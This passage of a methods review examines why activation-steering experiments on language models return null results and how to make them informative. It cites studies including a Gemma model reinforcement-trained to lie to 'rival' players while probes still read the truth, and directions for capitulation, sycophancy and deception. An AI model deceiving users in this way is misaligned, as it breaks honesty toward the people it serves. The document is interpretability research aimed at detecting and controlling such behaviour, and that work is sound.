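Some null results persist after researchers have tried many layers, tokens and doses. Others disappear when researchers keep the same injection site but change the vector, the kind of intervention or the outcome measure, which means the site wasn't the main problem.

### A wide search with no benefit

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve number puzzles. The model combines some of six given numbers to reach a target, writes down each step, and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. They wanted to know whether the model's activations contain a direction that indicates it is on track to solve the puzzle, and whether adding that direction produces more correct answers.

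By the end of the solution, probes on the model's activations predicted whether the final answer would be correct with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Nwadike and colleagues made steering vectors from the probes' weights and from differences of means, and trained others directly to make correct answers more likely. They tested these vectors at several points in the solution, at several strengths, and in the attention heads, the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream.

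No configuration consistently helped. In one test on 256 problems, adding difference-of-means vectors to attention heads corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four right ones, a net gain of 0.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly −1.9 to +2.7, so a large benefit is unlikely in that configuration. The trained vectors corrected five and spoiled three, and adding probe vectors to all 22 attention heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Applying steering more often mainly spoiled more answers.

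Steering at these sites changed how long the solutions were and how often the model backtracked, so the sites were not inert. The trained vectors are the most informative part of the experiment because their failure can't come from extracting a concept at the wrong layer or token. One likely reason for the null result is that the correct next step differs from puzzle to puzzle. A fixed vector that represents "this is going well" doesn't specify which two numbers to combine, wherever it is added.

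The search didn't cover every combination of settings, and a vector that varies with the puzzle might still work. It's also unclear how well results from a model this small apply to large ones.

### A readable bit and a floor effect

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. After training, it lied to rivals on every test trial. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals could still read the true bit perfectly from layer 4 to the final layer.

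Jayabahu added the probe's direction at the final prompt token to see whether the model would start telling rivals the truth. At doses of up to 8.6% of the residual stream's typical length, none of 1,000 answers became truthful. If steering made each answer truthful with probability p, the chance of seeing no truthful answers would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

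With a sample of 1,000, the rate of truthful answers is therefore at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to each dose separately and only to the layer, token and vector tested, so it gives no information about other layers or token positions.

Jayabahu notes that the null also has a floor effect. The model never told rivals the truth without steering either, so its rate of truthful answers to them could only rise. The experiment counted only which of two answer letters had the higher probability, so the vector could have greatly weakened the model's preference for the lie without changing any answer.

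An untrained copy of the model, which Jayabahu instructed to deceive rivals, told them the truth about 20% of the time, so its rate was not at the floor. Small doses left that rate between 21.4% and 22.6%, with no consistent trend. Larger doses had an effect at layer 32 of 42. On trials where the true bit was 1, the model was truthful 41.9% of the time without steering. This rose to 52.4% with a positive dose of 0.69 times the residual stream's norm and fell to 36.5% at the most negative dose. At the largest positive dose, 1.37 times the norm, the rate was 43.1%.

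Jayabahu also steered with a direction from a probe trained only on conversations with allies. At the same layer and token, over a similar range of doses, this direction moved the truthful rate between 16% and 93%. The first direction's weak effect at layer 32 is therefore mostly due to the vector. The first probe may be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt, while the ally-only probe may be reading something closer to whatever determines the answer. With allies, the truth and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can learn either.

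Layer still matters. In a sweep over layers 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 of the instructed model, both directions completely controlled the answer at layer 24 once the dose reached about 0.92, but neither had much effect at layer 40.

The sweep doesn't show whether location explains the null result in the reward-trained model, because Jayabahu ran it on the instructed model. In the reward-trained model, doses of up to 1.35 changed at most two of 1,000 answers. In a Qwen2.5-14B model trained on the same game, the first direction had no effect at a dose of 1.09, but at 2.18 the model was truthful on 57% of trials where the bit was 1. A vector more than twice as long as the activation it modifies may overwhelm the normal computation, so the effect at 2.18 is weak evidence that the model ordinarily uses the direction.

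### Vectors that may not capture the cause

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied whether models abandon correct answers under pressure. They asked trivia questions, then objected to the model's answer, for example by asking whether it was sure. For each model, they computed a direction from the difference between last-prompt-token activations when the model went on to give in and when it went on to hold firm. They compared activations within the same question so that differences between easy and hard questions wouldn't dominate the direction.

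They then removed this direction from the residual stream at every layer and counted how often the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. The probe score in the table measures how well the direction separated the two outcomes on questions left out of its calculation:

| Model | Probe score | Change in answer switches (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
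| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate of switching fell from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's probe score predicts whether removing it affects behaviour. If they're right, both nulls come from directions that capture the cause of capitulation poorly. The injection layer can't explain the nulls because the intervention covered all layers. The extraction site still could, since a different layer or token might have given a better direction.

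Three models are too few to establish the pattern, and the smallest model's null is weak. Its confidence interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, and its result differs from the larger Qwen model's by only about one standard error. The Llama result is a stronger null because its interval excludes a drop that large. But about 13% of Llama's replies degenerated into repetition, with and without the ablation. Aamir and Bin Adil didn't test whether adding the directions increases capitulation.

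A poor match between the vector and the behaviour may also explain why Walsh and Barkett barely changed Gemma's wagers when they steered with a direction for whether a gain or loss was settled. With coefficients from −50 to 150, the average wager rose by only 7 to 15 Swiss francs on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and it rose even when the coefficient was negative.

Some of their evidence doesn't depend on the injection site. They compared pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was settled. If the direction influenced wagers, pairs that differed more along it should also have had larger differences in wagers. The correlation was only 0.07 for wagers and 0.001 for risk ratings. This supports their view that the model represents the distinction without using it to choose a wager, at least along a direction from layer 18.

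The steering strength was probably not tiny compared with natural differences in activation. In the prompts that asked for wagers, settled and unsettled outcomes differed by an average of 137 units along the steering direction. If the steering coefficients use the same units, the largest one slightly exceeded that difference. But it could still have been too small, because Shih and colleagues needed function vectors many times longer than natural differences.

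The earlier classification task, a positive control, suggests that layer 18 isn't completely inert. Subtracting the vector there also lowered the share of "settled" answers slightly, to 12%. But the control used a slightly different vector, and it doesn't show whether any vector at that one layer and token could change a wager.

### Sign errors and the limits of localization

A model can also be hard to steer because it gives its current answer a much higher probability than the alternatives. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied cases where a model writes the wrong plus or minus sign partway through a calculation but gets everything after it right. They collected such errors from five models on two tasks, calculating determinants and integrating by parts.

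They used the logit lens to find the layer where the model favoured the sign it wrote most strongly. In both tasks, this was in the last quarter of the network for at least 70% of the clear-cut errors in every model. They identified the late layers that contributed most to the sign, then subtracted a direction for "minus" there. The table shows how often an incorrectly written minus changed to a plus at the largest of three doses:

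| Model | Determinant errors peaking late | Determinant signs changed | Integration signs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |

A random vector of the same size changed only one of 923 signs. Phi-4's errors peaked late most consistently, yet steering almost never changed them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that these errors favored the wrong sign by a median of 17.8 logits, making it more than 50 million times as likely as the right one. Stronger interventions reduced this margin without changing the sign, so counting sign changes alone hid a causal effect.

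Phi-4 was also less resistant to steering than the table suggests. When Agarwal and colleagues set the dose separately for each case, about half of the errors changed. Much of the null result at the standard dose was therefore due to the steering strength.

They also found that about 15 late layers contribute to Phi-4's choice of sign, so the model can lose one contribution and keep the others, similar to the self-repair described earlier. But when they replaced the outputs of the 15 layers that contributed most with average outputs, the margin fell by only 1.34 logits. This effect is so small that they may not have found the real source of the decision. A late peak in the logit lens is also weak evidence about where a decision comes from, because the lens measures how close the model is to writing a particular token. Four of the five models showed mostly late peaks on simple subtraction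 problems too.

The study supports its title if "localization" means finding where the written sign becomes most visible. It leaves open whether a better choice of layer would help with Phi-4, because the researchers chose the steering sites by each layer's contribution to the sign and not by comparing steering effects across sites.

Their explanation for why models differ also fits poorly with their Llama result. They suggest that steering works on layers that always push towards minus and fails on layers that strengthen whichever sign the model already prefers. Yet they describe Llama as the clearest example of the second kind, and steering changed 81% of its integration errors.

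### When patching works and steering doesn't

Two intervention methods can give different results even when they target the same concept. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested whether models can identify who is leaving in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". The answer is John, but a model that picks the nearest name will choose Mary. On these sentences, the small Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered only 25% of questions correctly, while a probe identified the right person from its activations 90% of the time.

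Lu and colleagues took one direction from the probe at layer 16 and another from a difference of means, and added each at the tokens for the two people. They reversed the vector where necessary so that a positive coefficient always favoured the correct person. No answer changed at any strength they tried, from −5 to 5. At strengths of 3 and above, steering mostly pushed the model towards one option, regardless of which person that option named.

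They then tried activation patching between sentences. To separate the effect of the right answer from general disruption, they took the success rate with activations from a sentence that had the right answer and subtracted the rate with activations from one that had the wrong answer. The net improvement was 37 percentage points at layer 26 and −5 points at layer 20.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the probe's direction isn't the one the model uses to answer. That may be true, but their steering and patching experiments differed in several ways. They added the direction at the probe's layer but tried patching at every layer from there to the end. Patching also replaced entire activations and included the verb's token as well as the two names. Adding a vector at layer 26 might have worked, in which case the null result from steering was at least partly due to location.

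The vector may also have been poor. Each model was tested on only 48 sentences, and the probe for this small model did much worse on sentences with verbs that weren't in its training data, probably because it had partly learned which verbs go with which answer. The small sample also weakens the null result. Steering corrected none of the 18 "promised"-type sentences that the model initially got wrong, but if those cases were independent, that is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 15%.

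The untuned version of the same model would allow a cleaner comparison. In that model, patching worked best at layers 18 to 20, and the probe was most accurate at layer 18. If both methods were applied at layer 18 to the same tokens, and patching succeeded but steering failed, the layer couldn't explain the difference.

Jayabahu came closer to this comparison by replacing the whole activation at the steering site. This reversed the model's answers every time, so later computation does use something there. But the patch changed everything at that token, including the bit and the speaker's role, so it doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction.

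Ablation can also fail because the information remains along other directions. When Jayabahu removed a direction for the bit, the behaviour stayed the same, but a new probe could still decode the bit perfectly from what remained. The model may have kept using that information, so Jayabahu draws no conclusion from the ablation null.

### When the outcome measure cancels the effect

Researchers often balance the labels in a multiple-choice test so that a preference for one letter doesn't look like a preference for a concept. This protects against false positives, but it can also hide a large effect of steering. Suppose that A is the sycophantic answer to 50 questions and B is the sycophantic answer to another 50. Without steering, the model chooses A half the time. Steering raises the probability of A to 80% on every question:

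expected sycophantic answers = (50 × 0.8) + (50 × 0.2) = 50

The total is the same as before, although the vector has changed the model's answers considerably. A letter bias of this kind is why Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice test didn't detect the rise in sycophancy in SmolLM3-3B. The balanced score correctly shows that the vector didn't increase sycophantic choices in this format, but it doesn't show that the vector had no effect on the model or that the layer was unsuitable.

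The same thing can happen without answer letters. In Walsh and Barkett's classification task, half of the outcomes were settled. Steering made the model answer "settled" more often, which raised accuracy on that half and lowered it on the other, so overall accuracy changed only from 52.0% to 51.5%.

Jayabahu's results at layer 24 are more extreme. A strong push in one direction made the instructed model truthful whenever the bit was 1 and deceptive whenever it was 0, and the opposite push did the reverse. Each value of the bit appeared in about half of the trials, so the overall truthful rate was about 50% in both cases. A researcher who compared only these rates would find no difference between the two interventions, even though they produced opposite answers.

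A vector for one property can also look ineffective when researchers measure another. Agarwal and colleagues' direction represents "minus", whether or not the sign is correct. When Llama calculated determinants, subtracting the direction corrected 33 wrong minus signs but also changed 131 of 138 correct ones. Overall accuracy could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how many wrong and correct minus signs the test included.

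A measure can also be too coarse to detect an effect. When Ferraz and colleagues steered Qwen models towards the action that the payoffs favoured, the probability of that action rose in all nine games where it was the best choice whatever the opponent did. When the models generated actual choices, the estimated effect across game types was 6.8 percentage points (interval −0.2 to 14.0), which was too imprecise to distinguish from the 2.7 points for a random vector. A researcher who recorded only choices could have reported a null result for an intervention that measurably changed the models' preferences.

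A null result can also depend on what counts as a changed answer. Aamir and Bin Adil counted switches to a wrong answer separately from cases where the model stopped giving an answer. For the smallest Qwen model in their ablation tests, combining the two counts reversed which kind of objection appeared more persuasive, though the reversed difference wasn't statistically significant. If a steering vector made a model stop answering instead of switching to a wrong answer, a study that counted only wrong answers would miss the effect.

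### Telling the causes apart

A location failure is the best explanation when the same kind of vector, at a comparable dose and with the same outcome measure, works at another layer or token. Other causes predict different results:

| Cause of the null | Observation that separates it from a location failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The concept doesn't drive the behaviour | Good vectors have no effect at any site, and natural variation in the concept doesn't predict the behaviour | Possibly the wagers of Walsh and Barkett |
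| One fixed vector can't produce the desired change | A vector trained for that outcome also fails across sites, while a vector suited to each input works | Possibly the number puzzles of Nwadike and colleagues |
| The vector captures the concept poorly | Another vector for the concept works at the same site and dose | The two directions at layer 32 in Jayabahu |
| The dose is too small | A larger dose works at the same site before the text breaks down | Phi-4 in Agarwal and colleagues |
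| The outcome is at a floor or ceiling | The unsteered rate is already near 0% or 100%, but the scores behind the answers move | Could apply to the reward-trained model in Jayabahu |
| Opposite effects cancel | Splitting the results by the correct label reveals shifts in opposite directions | The classification task of Walsh and Barkett |
| The outcome measure is too coarse | Probabilities change at the same site while generated choices show no clear effect | The games of Ferraz and colleagues |
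| Adding a vector is the wrong intervention | Patching works at the same layer and tokens while adding vectors fails over a range of doses | Suggested, but not isolated, by Lu and colleagues |
| Ablation leaves the information in place | A new probe can still read the concept after the ablation | The secret bit in Jayabahu |
| The sample is too small | The confidence interval includes an effect large enough to matter | Qwen2.5 1.5B in Aamir and Bin Adil |

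## How can a study make a null result informative?

A null result is informative if the experiment would probably have found an effect had there been one. A steering study can show this in stages, starting with checks that take little compute and reduce the number of steered replies it needs later.

### Start with patching

Activation patching is a good first step because it doesn't require a steering vector. If copying an activation from one run into another changes the behaviour, later computation uses something at that site, so a steering failure there is more likely to come from the vector or the steering strength.

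Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, studied how models guess what an invented drug does from the ending of its name. For example, a model may treat "dimicillin" as an antibiotic because real antibiotics end in "-cillin". The researchers patched activations from prompts with such names into prompts with names whose endings were also invented, such as "dimiglimto". In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, patching the last token of the name made the matching drug definition more likely at roughly layers 2 to 10. In later layers, patching had an effect mostly at the last token of the prompt.

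They then trained a steering direction at each layer of the same model and tested the best ones on 150 held-out prompts. At layer 8, steering changed the answer to "non-existent drug" in 84% of the prompts where the model had strongly preferred the definition. Steering the other way changed the answer to the definition in 76% of the prompts where the model had strongly preferred "non-existent drug". Layer 10 gave similar results, while a random direction and a direction trained at layer 23 had almost no effect.

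The layer-23 control doesn't fully isolate the effect of the layer, because training there had produced no useful direction. Adding the layer-8 direction at layer 23, with matched steering strength, would show whether steering at that layer was also a problem.

A study should also patch groups of tokens, in case several of them share the information. Even then, a failed patch doesn't prove that an added vector would fail at the same site. Patching is therefore better for deciding where to look first than for ruling sites out.

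### Sweep at a matched dose

The next step is to steer at a range of layers and tokens, giving each layer the same dose. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses this conversion:

α = η r / m

Here η is the dose, r is the average length of the residual stream at that layer, and m is the length of the steering vector. For a dose of 0.2 and a vector of length 1, the coefficient is 10 at a layer where the stream has an average length of 50, and 30 where the average is 150.

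Each token scheme needs its own range of coefficients. A researcher can find the largest coefficient that leaves the text coherent under each scheme, then test the same fractions of that maximum for every scheme.

The sweep should also use the outcome measure that the study will report. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, show why. They chose one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for detecting each concept and separately chose a window of five layers for steering it:

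| Concept | Best layer for detection | Steering window |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

They chose the windows by causal effect. The model read a transcript without the behaviour and answered whether the behaviour was present, while they steered only the transcript's tokens. They scored the effect as

effect = (S_steered − S_without) / (S_with − S_without)

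where S is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". S_without and S_with are the unsteered scores for transcripts without and with the behaviour. An effect of 1 means that steering changed the answer as much as the real behaviour would.

In one test of high-stakes steering on real conversations, this effect reached 1.34. But when the model wrote its own replies, a judge's rating of how high-stakes they were rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. A study that measured only the replies might have reported a null result for a vector that had clearly changed the model's judgement.

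The window may also have been wrong for written replies, since Bajwa and Poesio chose it using yes/no answers. They measured each layer's effect separately but then steered all five at once, which is a much stronger intervention. That could explain why steering the window for sycophancy gave an effect of −0.53 at the same coefficient they had used to choose the window.

Raj found a similar gap between multiple-choice questions and free text. With settings chosen on multiple-choice questions, steering towards sycophancy raised the average sycophancy rating of written replies from 2.29 to 2.77 on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal rating, from 2.62 to 2.51.

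### Check that the vector arrives and the site works

If steering has no effect, the researcher should use probes trained on unsteered text to check whether the change to the activations survives in later layers. The probes should read the reply's tokens as well as the steered token.

A probe signal that fades with depth suggests that later layers cancel or dilute it. If the signal stays at the steered token and never reaches the reply, the choice of token is more likely to be the problem. If it reaches the reply and the behaviour still doesn't change, that is stronger evidence, though not conclusive, that the model doesn't use this direction for the behaviour.

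The study also needs a positive control, which is an intervention at the same layer and tokens that should change the same outcome. A refusal vector that makes the model refuse shows that the code works and that the layer can affect refusal, but it is weak evidence that a vector there could change a wager or a sycophancy score.

A vector trained directly to change the outcome is a better control. At layer 8, Mo and colleagues' trained vector changed 76% of answers in one group, while a difference-of-means vector changed 30%. If a study's ordinary vector fails where a trained one works, the layer and token position aren't the main problem. If the trained vector fails too, the null result is still hard to interpret, because training may have found a poor vector.

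### What happens when a study tests 640 sites and doses

A thorough sweep creates a new problem. Suppose a researcher tests every layer of a 32-layer model with four token schemes and five doses:

32 × 4 × 5 = 640 cells

If steering has no effect in any of the 640 cells and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 32 (640 × 0.05) will look significant. If the test detects changes in either direction, about half of those will be in the direction the researcher hoped for. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the false positives may also form a run of adjacent layers that looks like a real peak.

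A narrow search can miss a real effect. Suppose steering works in 20 of the 640 cells. A researcher who tests one cell at random has about a 3% chance of choosing one where it works. Testing every cell, with an 80% chance of detecting each real effect, would find about 16 of the 20. It would also produce about 31 false positives among the other 620, so about two-thirds of the significant cells would be false.

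Picking the best cell also exaggerates its effect. If steering has no effect in any cell and the cells are independent, the highest of 640 estimates will typically be about three standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 4 points, the best cell would appear to raise the score by about 12 points.

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer, token position and steering coefficient on one set of prompts and test that choice once on another. The final test then keeps its 5% false-positive rate, however many combinations the researcher tried. Raj did this for seven behaviours in four models, choosing the layer and coefficient on validation questions and keeping them fixed for the test questions. Across 109 settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions, so the effects were evidently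 not a product of the search.

For a null result, a held-out test has a limitation, because it covers only the chosen cell. If that cell fails on new prompts, another one might still work. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about every cell can instead correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by that number:

0.05 / 640 ≈ 0.000078

Detecting the same effect with the same reliability then takes about three times as many prompts as a single test would.

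The correction can even guarantee a null result if the researcher calculates significance by resampling the data. With B resamples, the usual method can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1). Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had this problem in a secondary analysis in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, which made 1,300 comparisons with 10,000 resamples each. The smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001, but the strictest threshold was about 0.000038, so no comparison could have been significant. They noticed the problem and didn't treat the lack of significance as evidence of no difference. The 640-cell sweep would have the same problem with 10,000 resamples, and would need at least 12,799.

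### Compare the vector with ones that shouldn't work

Any large enough vector can change a model's output, so a study needs control vectors to show what an unrelated vector does. For each of the 109 settings, Raj tested 20 control vectors of each of three kinds. The first kind was a random vector of the same length as the real one. The second was extracted by the same procedure from the same examples, but with the labels shuffled to remove the concept. The third was a random vector scaled to disrupt the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did.

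The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124. The last column of the table shows how often the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls:

| Control | Average gain | Settings where the real vector beat the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, same disruption | 0.003 | 84% |

The shuffled-label vectors had almost no effect on average, but individual ones could have a substantial effect, so one shuffled vector is not enough as a control. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled vectors' effects in only 53% of settings. Shuffled vectors probably still contain other differences between the two answers, which raise the score in some cases and lower it in others.

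One random vector isn't enough either. Jung and colleagues steered OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote stories, using a direction for social events, such as a change in a relationship. At the second-highest strength, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24.4 points. But a random direction of the same size also lowered the share, by 6.6 points at that strength and 7.8 points at the highest.

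The choice of baseline can therefore create or hide a null result. At the second-highest strength, the random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 points. A vector that left the share unchanged would seem to have no effect compared with the unsteered stories, but it would be 6.6 points above the random direction. With only one random direction, we can't tell whether that drop is typical. A study should report both comparisons and use enough random vectors to show how much their effects vary.

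### Report how large an effect could remain

A nonsignificant result can be either a precise estimate near zero or a measurement too noisy to detect much. Suppose 30% of unsteered replies and 32% of steered replies are sycophantic. With 100 replies in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −11 to +15 percentage points, so the result is compatible with steering raising sycophancy by half. With 2,000 in each group, the interval runs from about −1 to +5, which makes any rise above 5 points unlikely.

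A better approach is to decide in advance what size of effect would matter, then check whether the interval excludes it. For example, the interval for the earlier result of 0 truthful answers in 1,000 excludes rates above 0.3%. Raj used the same approach for side effects, accepting a steering strength only if the interval excluded a loss of more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three general tests.

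Tight limits require a lot of data. When Raj retested the chosen settings on new questions, 44 of 55 met the 3-point limit again, but only 9 of 24 met the 1-point limit. Raj notes that some of the failures at 1 point may come from wide intervals rather than real losses.

To claim that steering raises sycophancy by less than 10 points in every cell of a sweep, a researcher needs the upper limit of the confidence interval to be below 10 in all 640 cells. This claim needs no correction for multiple tests, because every cell has to pass, but it needs very precise measurements. Even if steering has no effect in any cell, the highest estimate will be about three standard errors above zero, and its upper limit will be two more above that. The standard error must therefore be about 2 points or less. For a yes/no outcome near 50%, that takes about 1,250 replies per cell, or 800,000 in total.

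Patching could make this feasible. If it narrowed the search to six layers, two token schemes and three doses, the study would have 36 cells and need about 30,000 replies, but the claim would then cover only those cells.

### Can a score replace the sweep?

Several methods try to predict a good layer without steering, including prompt-boundary alignment and the Linear Accessibility Profile. Another, LayerNavigator, adds two scores at each layer:

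score = D + C

D is the separation between the two groups of activations along the steering direction, as a share of their total variation along it. C is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference in activations for each pair of examples. A high sum of D and C means that the groups are far apart and the pairs' differences point in similar directions.

*Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) compares the layer chosen by LayerNavigator with the best layer found by a full search. On ordinary inputs, the chosen layer was within three layers of the best in 27 of 36 combinations of model, task and steering method, but in one case it was 35 layers away. The paper also reports that small changes to the inputs could shift the chosen layer by up to 17 layers, though some of the average shifts in its results are as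 large as 20.

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, November 2026) treats the activation difference for each pair of examples as a point, after putting all coordinates on a common scale. Its score is the total length of the shortest tree of straight lines that connects all the points. If the points were 1, 2 and 4 on a line, the tree would have length 3. Adding 10 to every point would leave the length unchanged, so the score depends on how much the differences vary and not on their average, which is the steering vector.

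It's unclear why more variation should make a layer better for steering, since a single average vector then fits each example less well. Prompt-boundary alignment is based on the opposite assumption, that agreement between the differences is a good sign. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, at a fixed layer, more variation raises their score and lowers D. The two scores can therefore disagree, but the proof doesn't show which is right.

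They tested the methods on yes/no questions about six personality traits and goals. The table shows the average probability of the target answer when steering one layer. The unit-length version scales every difference to length one before building the tree:

| Model | No steering | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
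| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

On average, LayerNavigator scored 1.1 points higher than a random layer, TopoSteer 1.4 and the unit-length version of TopoSteer 2.6. Most of the 2.6-point gain comes from Qwen 3B. When Nguyen and colleagues also steered two or three layers at once, the main version of TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in seven of 15 comparisons, lost seven and tied one. The unit-length version won ten, lost four and tied one.

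A method that does test layers by steering averaged 81.3%, against 78.9% for TopoSteer, though part of its advantage may come from choosing layers separately for each prompt. It took 15.9 minutes for all six tasks and TopoSteer took 8.4, so avoiding steering tests saves only a few minutes on short questions like these.

These scores can help a researcher decide which layers to test first. They can't support a null result on their own, because a score that often finds a good layer may still miss the only one that works.

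### What to report and how to word the conclusion

A study that reports a steering null should include:

- the extraction and injection sites, including the position within the layer and how the software numbers layers
- the dose, and the dose at which the text became incoherent
- every combination of layer, tokens and dose tested, not only the best one
- which prompts the researchers used to choose the site and which they used to test it
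- the positive control and the probe readings in later layers
- the results for control vectors and for no steering
- the confidence interval for the effect, and the smallest effect that would matter

The wording can then match the evidence. In this table, X is the smallest effect that would matter:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| No effect detected at this site | One layer and token scheme, with the dose and interval reported |
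| No effect above X at this site | Intervals that exclude X at every usable dose tested, and a positive control that works there |
| No effect above X at any tested layer, with this token scheme | The same evidence at each layer in a sweep with matched doses |
| No effect of this direction above X at any tested site | The same evidence across layers and token schemes |

In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, Jung and colleagues added the direction for social events to Gemma-4-31B. At strength 4, this changed the share of social events by 0.5 points, with an interval from −4.6 to +5.5. At strength 8, the next one tested, 22 of the 30 stories degenerated. Jung and colleagues concluded only that Gemma showed no control comparable to OLMo's "under the tested protocol".

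That protocol covered one token scheme and one layer, which they chose for its probe accuracy. The interval makes a rise of more than 5.5 points unlikely at strength 4, but they had no positive control at that layer in Gemma. By the standards in the table, the result supports only the first conclusion, that they detected no effect at this site.
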